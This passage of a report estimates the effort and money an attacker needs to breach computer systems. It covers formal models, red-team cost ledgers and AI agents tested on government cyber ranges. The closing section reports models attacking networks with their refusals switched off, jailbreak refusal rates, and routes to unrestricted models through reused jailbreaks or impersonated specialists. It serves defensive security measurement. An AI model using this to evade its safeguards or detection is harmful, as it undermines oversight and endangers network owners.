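- They invent attacks that neither they nor the owner had imagined at the start, so there is no fixed set of inputs to sample from.
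- Some systems might withstand unlimited effort. R(e) would then never reach zero, and the mean effort would be infinite.

Modelling the combined effort of several attackers is harder still. If they act independently and face the same constant hazard rate, the chance of a breach depends only on their total effort, so a thousand people who spend an hour each are as dangerous as one person who spends a thousand hours. An owner whose system had survived a thousand curious amateurs could then claim that it would probably survive a six-month professional attack, which is hard to believe.

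Littlewood and colleagues also recommended starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. Reliability researchers had already failed to find convincing ways to measure extremely high reliability in software. An owner who wants to keep out state attackers has the same problem, because a system secure enough to do so produces almost no data on breaches.

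### Students attacking a real network

Some of the same researchers tested whether it was possible to collect such data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Final-year students with a special interest in computers attacked 22 Unix workstations and their file server while other people were using them. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations, but not to the server. The experimenters planted no flaws, but they banned some attacks that could have harmed other users, which made the exercise less realistic.

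Later experiments produced enough breaches for statistical analysis. In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) proposed that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, attackers study the system and seldom get in. Their earlier version, *An Empirical Model of the Security Intrusion Process* (1996), attributed any breach in this phase to luck. In the standard attack phase, the student attackers succeeded far more often. The chance of success falls again in the innovative phase, when attackers have used up the standard methods and must devise new ones.

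The times between breaches in the standard phase seemed to follow an exponential distribution, which implies a roughly constant hazard rate. The analysis used 59 breaches, so if they were independent, the sampling error in the average time would be about 13%. The larger uncertainty is whether the result applies to anyone except students attacking a university network in the 1990s.

We can also infer little about a well-defended target from a constant hazard rate in the middle phase. If the owner has fixed every known flaw, the standard methods fail and the attacker soon has to innovate. The experiment provides the least evidence about this innovative phase, where a state attacking a careful company would probably spend most of its effort.

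### The McQueen model

Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory in the United States needed a number for a particular industrial control system and could not wait for better data. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, estimated how long an attacker needs to gain a given level of control over one component, such as a server. They distinguished three processes:

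1. The component has a known flaw, and the attacker already has an exploit that works on it.
2. The component has known flaws, but the attacker must find or write an exploit.
3. The attacker cannot use any known flaw and must wait for a new one or discover it.

The expected time to compromise, in days, is a weighted average of the times for the three processes:

T = t₁P₁ + t₂(1 − P₁)(1 − u) + t₃u(1 − P₁)

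P₁ is the probability that the attacker has an exploit ready:

P₁ = 1 − exp(−vm/k)

where v is the number of known flaws on the component, m the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k the number of known flaws in all products. The probability that none of the component's flaws is usable is u = (1 − a)ᵛ, where a is the share of flaws that an attacker of this skill can exploit. The three times are:

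- t₁ = 1
- t₂ = 5.8 × (v + 1)/(av + 1)
- t₃ = (1/a − 0.5) × 30.42 + 5.8

The fraction in t₂ is the average number of flaws the attacker has to try, in random order, before finding a usable one. (McQueen and colleagues wrote it as a long sum, which simplifies to this.) Skill enters through m and a:

| Skill | Exploits ready (m) | Share of flaws usable (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50 | 0.15 |
| Beginner | 150 | 0.30 |
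| Intermediate | 250 | 0.55 |
| Expert | 450 | 1.00 |

Take an expert attacking a component with 11 known flaws, with k = 9,447. Then vm/k = 0.524 and P₁ = 0.41. An expert can use every flaw, so u = 0 and the first attempt always works, which makes t₂ equal to 5.8 days. The result is

T = 0.41 × 1 + 0.59 × 5.8 = 3.8 days

The constants came from very different kinds of evidence:

| Constant | Origin |
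|---|---|
| 1 day to use a ready exploit | A compromise between an expert's remark that preparing an attack takes "a few days" and the Chalmers experiments, in which pairs of students needed about four hours |
| 5.8 days to obtain an exploit | The average delay between the announcement of a flaw and the release of exploit code, from a 2004 report by the security company Symantec |
| 30.42 days between new flaws | Eric Rescorla's data on operating systems |
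| 9,447 known flaws | A count from ICAT, a public database |
| 50 exploits for a novice | The number of easy exploits on the Metasploit website; the higher numbers assume that the supply grows with skill |
| Share of flaws usable | One expert's judgement of 20 flaws |

McQueen and colleagues used the model to evaluate a security upgrade. The upgrade had reduced the number of serious flaws found by a scanning program by 86%, from 154 to 21. But the attacker's best route ran through a component whose flaws had only fallen from 19 to 11.

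| Attacker | Before upgrade | After upgrade | If no flaws were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 2.9 days | 3.8 days | 21.0 days |
| Intermediate | 6.5 days | 7.6 days | 45.9 days |
| Beginner | 13.2 days | 15.2 days | 92.0 days |

An upgrade that removed six-sevenths of the flaws therefore delayed an expert by less than a day.

These results depend heavily on the constants. In 2026, Anthropic engineers got a working exploit from an AI model overnight. If obtaining an exploit takes one day instead of 5.8, the expert needs one day both before and after the upgrade, so the upgrade no longer slows the expert down.

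Updating a single constant can also make the model worse. Public lists now contain more than 300,000 known flaws. Setting k = 300,000 and leaving everything else unchanged raises the expert's time from 3.8 to 5.7 days, even though finding flaws in other products does not make this component safer. The attacker's stock of exploits has grown too, but no reliable count of it exists.

The third process is also mathematically inconsistent. McQueen and colleagues assumed that new flaws appear at a constant rate, but they subtracted half of the average interval on the grounds that an attacker starts, on average, halfway between two discoveries. With a constant rate, the average wait from any moment is the full interval of 30.42 days. Correcting this raises the expert's time with no known flaws from 21.0 to 36.2 days. A later revision, *The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security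 Risk Estimation*, aimed to fix mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the model.

McQueen and colleagues acknowledged that their estimates "have not been validated" and that exploits are not in fact spread evenly over flaws, because attackers are more likely to have exploits for widely used products.

### From one component to a network

An attacker usually has to pass through several accounts or machines. *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaâniche, 1996) represents a computer system as a privilege graph. Each node is a set of privileges, such as those of one user's account, and each arrow is a way of using one set to obtain another. The paper then converts the graph into a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the current state.

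If the analyst gives each arrow from state i to state j a success rate λᵢⱼ per hour of effort, the mean effort to failure from state i is

Mᵢ = Eᵢ + Σⱼ pᵢⱼMⱼ

Here Eᵢ = 1/Σⱼλᵢⱼ is the average effort spent in state i before leaving it, and pᵢⱼ = λᵢⱼEᵢ is the probability of moving next to state j. The attacker's target state has M = 0.

Suppose an intruder with an ordinary employee's account wants the administrator's. A direct attack takes 100 hours on average. Taking over a colleague's account takes 25 hours on average, and getting from there to the administrator's takes another 20. The two attacks from the first account succeed at rates of 0.01 and 0.04 per hour, so the first success comes after 20 hours on average, and 80% of the time it gives the intruder the colleague's account. The mean effort to failure is therefore 20 + 0.8 × 20 = 36 hours.

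That is less than the 45 hours of the quicker route alone, because the formula counts each hour of effort in full toward both attacks. A single intruder who had to divide the time between them would take longer.

The result also depends on how the analyst assumes the attacker behaves. For example, the system might also have a trainee's account that takes 20 hours to capture, with another 200 hours needed to reach the administrator from it. If the intruder always continues from the newest account and never goes back, the mean effort rises to 10 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.5 × 200 = 118 hours. Adding this weakness has more than tripled the system's apparent security. Letting the intruder return to earlier options removes the absurdity, but the analyst must then track many more combinations of accounts.

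Researchers applied the method outside the laboratory. Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche (1999), in *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security*, used effort measures to monitor a large working system for nearly two years. Ortalo and Deswarte, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*, extended the method to a medium-sized bank agency. These trials showed that an administrator can calculate the scores regularly, but checking whether the scores are right would require comparing them with the effort that real attackers spent.

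In *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (2006), McQueen, Boyer and colleagues built a similar graph for industrial control, with stages of an attack as its nodes. In *Estimating a System's Mean Time-to-Compromise* (2008), Leversage and Byres divided the network into attack zones. They modelled the attacker's choice of path on the behaviour of predatory animals, then estimated the time spent in each state. This gives a time-to-compromise interval for an attacker of a given skill.

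Leversage and Byres drew on physical security and offered their estimate of mean time to compromise as a way to compare systems. Like a safe's rating, the estimate may be stated in minutes or days, but analysts calculate it, whereas testers rate a safe by attacking it.

### Attack-surface scores

Another approach measures how much of a system an attacker can reach instead of estimating time. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing published the best-known version in 2011. They counted three kinds of resource that outsiders can use to send data into a program or get data out: methods (pieces of code that handle the data), channels (such as network connections) and data items (such as files). They weighted each resource by the damage it could do divided by the effort needed to reach it, then added up the weights for each kind.

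A method's privileges stand for damage, and the access rights needed to call it stand for effort. Suppose administrator privileges count as 5 and ordinary privileges as 2, while access rights count as 1 for a stranger and 2 for a logged-in user. A program with 40 ordinary methods open only to logged-in users scores 40 × 2/2 = 40, while one with four administrator methods open to anyone scores 4 × 5/1 = 20. The second program has half the attack surface, but a stranger who finds one flaw in it could take over the whole machine.

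The score adds up all the ways into a system, although an attacker needs only the easiest one. It also ignores code quality, so a method full of errors counts the same as a flawless one with the same privileges and access rules. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016), in *A Survey on Security Metrics*, add that removing a security program shrinks the attack surface without necessarily improving security. They also discuss a variant that counts only the parts attackers have used. It helps explain past incidents, but attackers may use different parts in future.

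The score is most useful to a developer choosing between two versions of the same program, where removing an unneeded network service is usually an improvement. It isn't measured in money or time, so it can't show whether a system meets a requirement stated in either.

### Simulating the attacker's choices

*Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)*, by LeMay, Ford and colleagues, models an attacker who has preferences and a plan. It describes an attack as a series of steps. For each step, the analyst specifies the access, knowledge or skill required, the cost and duration, the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and the chance of detection. A separate profile describes the attacker's starting access, skills, goals and priorities.

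At each point the simulated attacker chooses the available step with the highest value of

w_C·U_C + w_P·U_P + w_D·U_D

where the three U terms rate the step's cost, expected payoff and risk of detection from 0 to 1, with higher values for what the attacker prefers. The weights w express how much the attacker cares about each. The computer then draws the outcome at random and the attacker chooses again. One option is always to do nothing. A more sophisticated attacker looks several steps ahead, as a chess player does, and takes into account that any of those steps may fail.

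Suppose two attackers can enter a company's network through its remote-access system or by walking into the building.

| | Cost rating | Payoff rating | Detection rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote access | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Entering the building | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

A thief with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 scores remote access at 0.68 and going to the building at 0.51, so the thief attacks remotely. An intelligence service that cares mainly about the payoff, with weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, scores them at 0.41 and 0.72, so it sends someone to the building.

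After simulating many attacks, the analyst can estimate the probability of a compromise within a given period and see which steps attackers choose most often. This method is more realistic than a random walk through a graph, and it can represent a state attacker that accepts high costs. But the analyst has to supply the state's priorities and the cost and success rate of every step. The simulated attackers can also only take steps that somebody entered, so the model gives zero probability to any attack nobody thought of.

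### Observed intrusions

Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) is the largest test of the exponential assumption. It analysed intrusions detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. If intrusions occurred at a constant rate, the times between them would follow an exponential distribution, but a log-normal distribution, which allows for more very long intervals, fitted significantly better. For the time to a computer's first intrusion, the best fit was a Pareto distribution, which has an even longer tail. Holm also found that the intervals between intrusions on the same computer tended to get shorter.

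The Pareto result does not necessarily contradict Jonsson and Olovsson. If each computer has its own constant intrusion rate, and these rates follow a gamma distribution, the times to first intrusion across all computers will follow a form of the Pareto distribution. Holm also measured calendar time on the victims' computers, not the attackers' effort, and could include only detected intrusions, so the data would omit attackers careful enough to avoid detection.

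Even so, differences between computers make an average misleading. Suppose half of a company's computers last 10 days on average before the first intrusion and the other half last 1,000 days. The overall average is 505 days. An exponential distribution with that average predicts that 6% of the computers will be compromised in the first 30 days, but the true figure is 49%. An attacker who needs only one computer will get in long before day 505.

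Vilhelm Verendel had already reviewed the wider field in *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009), which covered work published between 1981 and 2008. He found that researchers had rarely tested their methods against data from real operations and had taken many assumptions from other fields without evidence that these held for security. It was therefore unclear whether most of the methods worked.

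In *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), Iannacone and Bridges reviewed models that express security in money. They described the difficulty of finding accurate inputs as a main drawback of all the models, including their own, and found that few researchers checked which inputs affected the results most.

### Inputs that remain guesses

The known flaws on a machine and the accounts and connections in a network are fairly easy to count, but each model's inputs about the attacker are mostly judgement. These inputs include the share of flaws that a person of given skill can exploit, the hours each step takes, the attacker's private stock of exploits, and the priorities that determine which route a state would choose.

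One input to McQueen's model is the share of flaws a novice can use, set at 15% because an expert judged three of a sample of 20 to be easy enough. Even if every judgement was correct, so small a sample is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 38%. For a component with no known flaws, the model estimates that a novice needs 193 days to compromise it. The sampling error alone widens that to roughly 70 to 940 days.

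An evaluator could not use such a model to check a requirement that a system withstand a novice for 180 days. Comparing two designs is safer, because some errors affect both equally. But a comparison can also depend on a single constant, as it did for the upgrade that seemed to delay an expert by almost a day.

Littlewood and colleagues suggested getting better inputs from controlled experiments, in which researchers record and interview "tame" attackers as they work on a chosen system. A red team that logs its hours, tools and failed attempts can supply such data for the system it attacks.

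## How a red team exercise is turned into a cost estimate

The US military's research agency, DARPA, began paying for this kind of data in the late 1990s. From July 1998 its Information Assurance Program used a red team from the government's Sandia National Laboratories to test new defences against a realistic attacker. In 2000 Gregg Schudel, an engineer at the contractor GTE/BBN, and Bradley Wood of Sandia presented "Adversary Work Factor as a Metric for Information Assurance". Their hypothesis, quoted in Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?*, was that the attacker's work factor is "a quantifiable metric that yields valuable insights" into the strengths and weaknesses of complex systems.

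### The DARPA experiments

Schudel and Wood describe the team and its early results in a companion paper, which appears in Anderson, Bozek and colleagues' *Research on Mitigating the Insider Threat to Information Systems* (2000). The team played a terrorist group more skilled than professional hackers but less skilled than a foreign intelligence service. The group could buy anything on the open market, raise up to a few million dollars, and obtain all the design documents for its target. It was very cautious, because discovery before the attack would ruin the operation. The team's attacks could last from a week to five months, according to Sandia's *Keep telling yourself*.

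A review in April 1999 found that the team followed essentially the same process on every mission. It gathered intelligence, explored the live network, prepared and rehearsed the attack, and then carried it out, or gave up if every available attack was too risky. The team spent most of its time gathering intelligence, so timing only the attack, as in a safe test, would have left out most of the work.

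Three of the 1999 exercises tested whether a particular kind of defence would hinder the team.

| Defence | Exercise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Several layers of security technology | Laboratory attack | The team tended to work around the layers. Poorly coordinated layers could also interfere with one another, which an attacker could use to disrupt service. |
| "Wrappers" that add security controls to Windows NT | Analysis without an attack | The wrappers seemed to stop some attacks, but a clever attacker could reach the same goals with others. |
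| A network that changes its configuration while running | Laboratory attack | Early data suggested that the attacker's work factor rose, though partly because of unexpected results. |

The first two defences added obstacles without necessarily adding to the attacker's effort. One team member asked why anyone would attack a hardened network if the same data was on "a nice juicy defenseless host". In another experiment for the same programme, *Layering Boundary Protections* (Johnson and Benzinger, 2000) found that layers did have a cumulative effect against attacks from outside, but attackers could often go around them. The two results are compatible because a layer raises the work factor only if it is on the route that takes the attacker the least effort.

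The changing network may have done better because it interfered with intelligence gathering, the team's most time-consuming activity. *Dynamic approaches to thwart adversary intelligence gathering* (Kewley, Fink and colleagues, 2001) describes a version that kept changing the addresses and port numbers in network traffic. An attacker who had spent a week mapping such a network might find the map out of date.

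A large DARPA war game in 1998, with two red teams, produced less useful data than careful experiments did. *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary* (Kewley and Bouchard, 2001) describes later experiments, each with a stated hypothesis that the results could support or refute. *Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003) reports that DARPA ran more than a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams between April 1999 and early 2003.

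Schudel and Wood wanted other red teams to check the results, since almost everything they had reported came from one group of people. In 2001, Wood and Julie Bouchard, another member of the Sandia team, proposed "red team work factor" as a security measurement, which Bodeau and Graubart later found too vague. Vaughn, Henning and Siraj's *Information Assurance Measures and Metrics* describes a workshop on security ratings held in Virginia in May 2001. Participants considered penetration testing one of the most useful measures of a system's security, but they classed adversary work factor as subjective or qualitative. They also wanted a good metric to give the same result when different evaluators repeated the assessment, which penetration tests don't reliably do.

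Even so, the idea appeared in system requirements. In a keynote talk, Sanders gave the example of a messaging system that had to keep all its critical functions during a sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months to plan. This requirement specifies the attacker's quality and planning time, but someone would still have to estimate the cost of such an attack.

### Capability and commitment

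Sandia's own training material suggests what to record. Sandia's *Identify Relevant Target Metrics* (2008) defines attack-based metrics as those that describe the capabilities and commitment an attacker needs to carry out a given attack. Commitment includes intensity (for example, willingness to go to prison), the need for stealth, and time. Capability covers three kinds of work, which Sandia's *Collect Data to Address Target Metrics* (2008) measures separately:

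- **Discovery** is finding the opportunity, for example by learning which contractor maintains the servers.
- **Development** is preparing the attack, for example by writing an exploit.
- **Execution** is carrying it out, for example with the help of an insider.

The analyst assigns values to each step of an attack and compares them with what a particular attacker has. Sandia's *Analyze Risk Associated with the Target Metrics* (2008) provides a table of eight threat levels for this comparison. A level 8 attacker works alone for days or weeks and won't risk being caught. A level 1 attacker has hundreds of technical staff, can spend years or decades, and will sacrifice its members' lives. The analyst can also model a new defence by raising the skill that a step requires, say from 3 to 5, although the increase is a judgement.

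This method can rule out attackers who could afford an attack but couldn't carry it out. Suppose an attack costs only $100,000 but requires someone to take a job at the company and wait two years. A level 5 group, which plans for weeks or months and has only short-term access to buildings, can't do this even if it has the money. Sandia's slides treat money as a "resource multiplier" and note that spending it may add nothing to an attacker's abilities. A cost estimate should state the skills, access and time an attack needs as well as its price.

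### From a log to an estimate

A red team can produce such an estimate in seven steps.

1. **Set the goal and the rules.** The goal should be a specific result, such as copying a certain file, with a starting point and a deadline. Robbins, Clem and colleagues (2007), in *Red Teaming for Program Managers*, another Sandia course, advise clients to plan the measurements in advance and to avoid rules that restrict the team too much.
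2. **Log hours by person, skill and route.** The team should do this as it works, because people remember hours badly. It should leave out the time it spends briefing the client and writing the report, which a thief would not need.
3. **Add tools, exploits, infrastructure and access.** These include things the team already owned, such as an exploit left over from an earlier job.
4. **Record failed routes.** For each one, the log should give the hours spent and the reason the team stopped.
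5. **Price what the client gave free.** This may be a network diagram, a working login, or a leg-up past a stage where the team got stuck. Permission is also valuable, since a real attacker might have to pay people to risk prison.
6. **State the chance of success and the chance of detection.** An attack that sets off alarms may be useless to a spy and acceptable to a thief.
7. **Report a range.** The report should explain which entries are uncertain and which accounting rules the team used.

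Here is an invented example. A company asks a red team to copy a confidential file from its internal network within three months, starting from the internet. The team succeeds, and its ledger looks like this:

| Item | Hours | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on staff and systems | 120 | $150 | $18,000 |
| Deceptive emails that captured a login | 80 | $250 | $20,000 |
| Writing attack software | 200 | $300 | $60,000 |
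| Moving through the network and copying the file | 180 | $250 | $45,000 |
| Abandoned: attack on the remote-access system | 200 | $300 | $60,000 |
| Abandoned: attempt to enter the building | 40 | $250 | $10,000 |
| Servers and web addresses | – | – | $3,000 |
| Licence for commercial attack tools | – | – | $12,000 |
| Network diagram from the client (estimated) | 60 | $250 | $15,000 |
| **Total** | **880** | | **$243,000** |

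The team spent $228,000. The other $15,000 is its guess at what mapping the network would have cost without the client's diagram. If the team thinks the mapping could have taken anywhere from 20 to 200 hours, the guess ranges from $5,000 to $50,000 and the total from $233,000 to $278,000.

The chance of success is harder to estimate, because the team made only one attempt and has to judge how much luck it had. For example, it may have captured the login from an employee who was about to report the email. Suppose the team estimates that half of equally skilled teams would have succeeded on this budget, and that the company would have detected 30% of them. It could then report that an attacker who hires everyone at market rates would need to spend about $230,000 to $280,000 for an even chance of copying the file within three months, with a 30% risk of detection.

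### How accounting choices change the total

The same ledger gives very different totals under other accounting rules. In this table, the state pays its staff $60 an hour, or about $125,000 a year.

| Accounting rule | Total |
|---|---|
| Charge everything in full at consultancy rates | $243,000 |
| Leave out the abandoned routes | $173,000 |
| Spread the attack software and licence over six attacks | $183,000 |
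| Price all labour at the state's salary rate | $67,800 |
| Make all three changes | $33,400 |

The totals range from $33,400 to $243,000, a more than sevenfold difference, although the team did the same work in every case. Each rule can be correct for some attacker, so this range is not a margin of error. An analyst should choose the attacker first and then apply the rules that fit.

An attacker who doesn't know which route works will also spend money on routes that fail, so that attacker's total should include the cost of the abandoned routes. Leaving them out is like pricing the OpenBSD flaw by the single run that found it. Another team would abandon different routes, so the $70,000 spent here is only one sample of what the search might cost. Someone who has read the red team's report already knows the route and can skip the search.

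The share of a reusable tool's cost that counts toward one attack depends on how often the attacker can use the tool. A newcomer pays the full $72,000 for the software and licence. A busy criminal group might spread that cost over six victims, as in the table, but if the second victim's security staff discover the software and publish its details, the group may have to rewrite it. An attacker who already owns working tools pays only the marginal cost of using them.

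Labour makes the largest difference to the estimate. Consultancy rates include profit, insurance and idle time between contracts, while salaries leave out recruitment, training and buildings. A state with only a few suitable specialists must also give up some other operation to run this one. If the team reports the 880 hours by skill as well as the dollar figure, readers can apply their own rates.

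### An assumption of $1,000 an hour

A US Army study shows how much can depend on the hourly rate. The study, *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (Colbert, Kott and Knachel, 2018), describes a war game in which experts discussed how to attack and defend a fictional factory that packages meals. The red team proposed five attacks and estimated their costs, pricing each hour of its work at $1,000. It thought three of the attacks were certain to succeed if the factory did not improve its defences.

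| Attack | Estimate | Cost at $1,000 an hour | Cost at $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in through the wireless network | 244 hours | $244,000 | $48,800 |
| Coerce an employee into planting a device or malicious software | $65,000 | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Get an accomplice hired | $320,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |

At $1,000 an hour, using the employee is by far the cheapest of the three. At any rate below about $266 an hour, the wireless attack is cheaper. A defender who accepted the first figure might spend money on supervising staff when the wireless network needed it more. (The last column assumes that the two lump sums don't depend on the hourly rate. They include some research, so they might fall slightly.)

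The 244 hours also include 120 hours of cracking passwords by trying one after another, which a computer can do unattended. Without those hours, the wireless attack costs $124,000 even at the original rate.

In the same study, a $144,000 package of defences raised the cost of the attack through an employee only from $65,000 to $69,000, but it cut the estimated chance of success from 100% to 8%. The package would look almost useless if judged only by the attack's cost.

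### Observed costs and guessed costs

Nobody attacked anything in the war game, so all its costs and probabilities were guesses. Most red teams also have to guess some costs, because they can't lawfully blackmail an employee and have no time to try every route. Sandia's slides recommend either carrying out attacks and measuring them or asking several experts, and note that experts can be cheaper. Live exercises are rare because they are expensive, according to *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise*, which describes a DARPA exercise that ran from October 2002 to May 2003.

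The report should list guessed costs separately from observed ones and explain where each came from, because a guess supports a weaker conclusion. The team in the ledger copied the file, so its spending, plus a fair price for the diagram, is an upper bound on the cost of the theft. Suppose the team adds that an employee would probably have copied the file for $150,000. If that is right, the company's work factor is at most $150,000, and the most important number in the report comes from the one attack that nobody tried. Averaging the two amounts would give $196,500, which is not the cost of either attack.

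A team can check some of its guesses against its own log. Before starting each route, it writes down how many hours it expects to need. If routes it expected to take 50 hours usually take 100, it should probably double its estimates for similar routes it didn't try. The correction wouldn't apply to the bribe, because the team may underestimate software work and still overestimate how hard it is to bribe someone.

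## Attack costs measured with AI agents

The red team in the invented ledger attacked only once, so it had to guess how lucky it had been. Its members could not start again because they would remember the way in, and twelve fresh teams would have cost the client about $2.7 million. An AI agent, a model that works through a task on its own with software tools, can attack the same network many times from the same starting point. Each run also has a metered price, because developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The tester therefore gets a success rate and a distribution of costs.

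Testers have to restore the network between runs, or they will underestimate the cost of later attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model that saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made against the same target.

### The first completed range

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges to measure attacks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network with a planted 32-step route to full control. AISI estimated that human experts would need 20 hours to complete the route.

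In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 runs.

An attacker who can retry cheaply doesn't need a high success rate, as with repeated email campaigns. If the runs are independent, seven runs at a 30% success rate, or three at 60%, give a better than 90% chance of at least one success. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that attackers already accept repeated failure if each attempt is cheap enough.

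Ten runs are still a small sample. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so an attacker who wants a 90% chance of succeeding at least once might need as few as three runs or more than thirty. The later version's improvement could also be partly luck.

Each run on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. In another AISI test, which used a set of hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks with 2.5 million tokens per task, but not the sixth. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt. A tester who had stopped at the limit would have overestimated the sixth task's resistance to an attacker who could afford more tokens.

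### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route, so a model has to find its own.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

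| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Both successful models cost roughly $10 an hour to run, so GPT-6.2 Astra was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. On this evidence, an attacker with $50 would have about a one-in-twelve chance of success, and an attacker with $168 an even chance. A 90% chance would require close to what the most expensive runs cost. All twelve runs succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

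An attacker can also spend more to finish sooner. Starting twelve copies of the agent at once and stopping when the first succeeds might take five or six hours and cost about $650. On a real network, though, twelve agents would be easier to notice than one.

Three conditions made the attack easier. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team to watch for intruders and respond. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI considered their starting position equivalent to an assumed breach, in which the attacker already has a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold.

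The $168 is the cost of getting from a foothold to control of an unwatched network. AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do, so this is an upper bound on the attacker's cost under these conditions, and better tools or instructions might lower it. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't establish a lower bound, since AISI noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

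Some news coverage compared the five-hour run with the five months AISI spent on the range. As Thesis9 points out, AISI spent those months building the test, not trying to pass it.

### Human hours as the unit

AISI compares models with people using a set of self-contained hacking tasks, and assigns each task the time a human expert would need. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to calculate a time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a given probability, usually 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task.

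*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applies a similar method to five sets of tasks, from terminal commands that take less than a minute to challenges that take hours. It fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 1, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 95% of 13-minute tasks. The same model therefore has a horizon of four hours, one hour or 13 minutes, depending on the reliability an attacker needs.

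In November 2025 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, which is almost threefold growth in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold. The five sets of tasks gave a doubling time of about five months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends by a wide margin.

They also came close to the limit of what the test can measure. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI has few human timings for these six tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

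Human hours measure the skilled labour an agent can replace. At $250 an hour, the rate the red team's ledger used for most of its work, the 20 hours for The Last Ones would cost $5,000. That is the cost to an attacker without a model, since an attacker who has one pays for tokens instead. An estimate in human hours doesn't change when developers change their prices, as long as the experts being timed don't use AI agents themselves.

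### Costs outside the meter

The token bill is a marginal cost, so it excludes the cost of developing the model, which doesn't matter to an attacker who can rent one. A state that has to train its own model must include the development cost, although it can spread that cost over every operation that uses the model.

Access to an unrestricted model is a separate expense. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't translate directly into a price, because an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can reuse it until OpenAI notices. OpenAI also offers a more permissive version to approved security specialists, so an attacker might try to bribe or impersonate one.

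A patient attacker can wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without supervision. AISI estimates that these models trail the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten (The Decoder, *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*). They are also much cheaper to run. If the lag holds, an open model will match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027, though AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

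The attacker must also choose a target, set up the agent and get a foothold, all of which AISI did for the models. On a watched network, the foothold can matter far more than the tokens. Suppose each foothold costs $20,000, as the captured login did in the red team's ledger, and the company's staff detect and expel the agent four times out of five. The attacker then needs five footholds on average:

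5 × ($20,000 + $168) ≈ $101,000

Halving the price of a run would save the attacker about $420. An agent that escaped detection half the time would save about $60,000.

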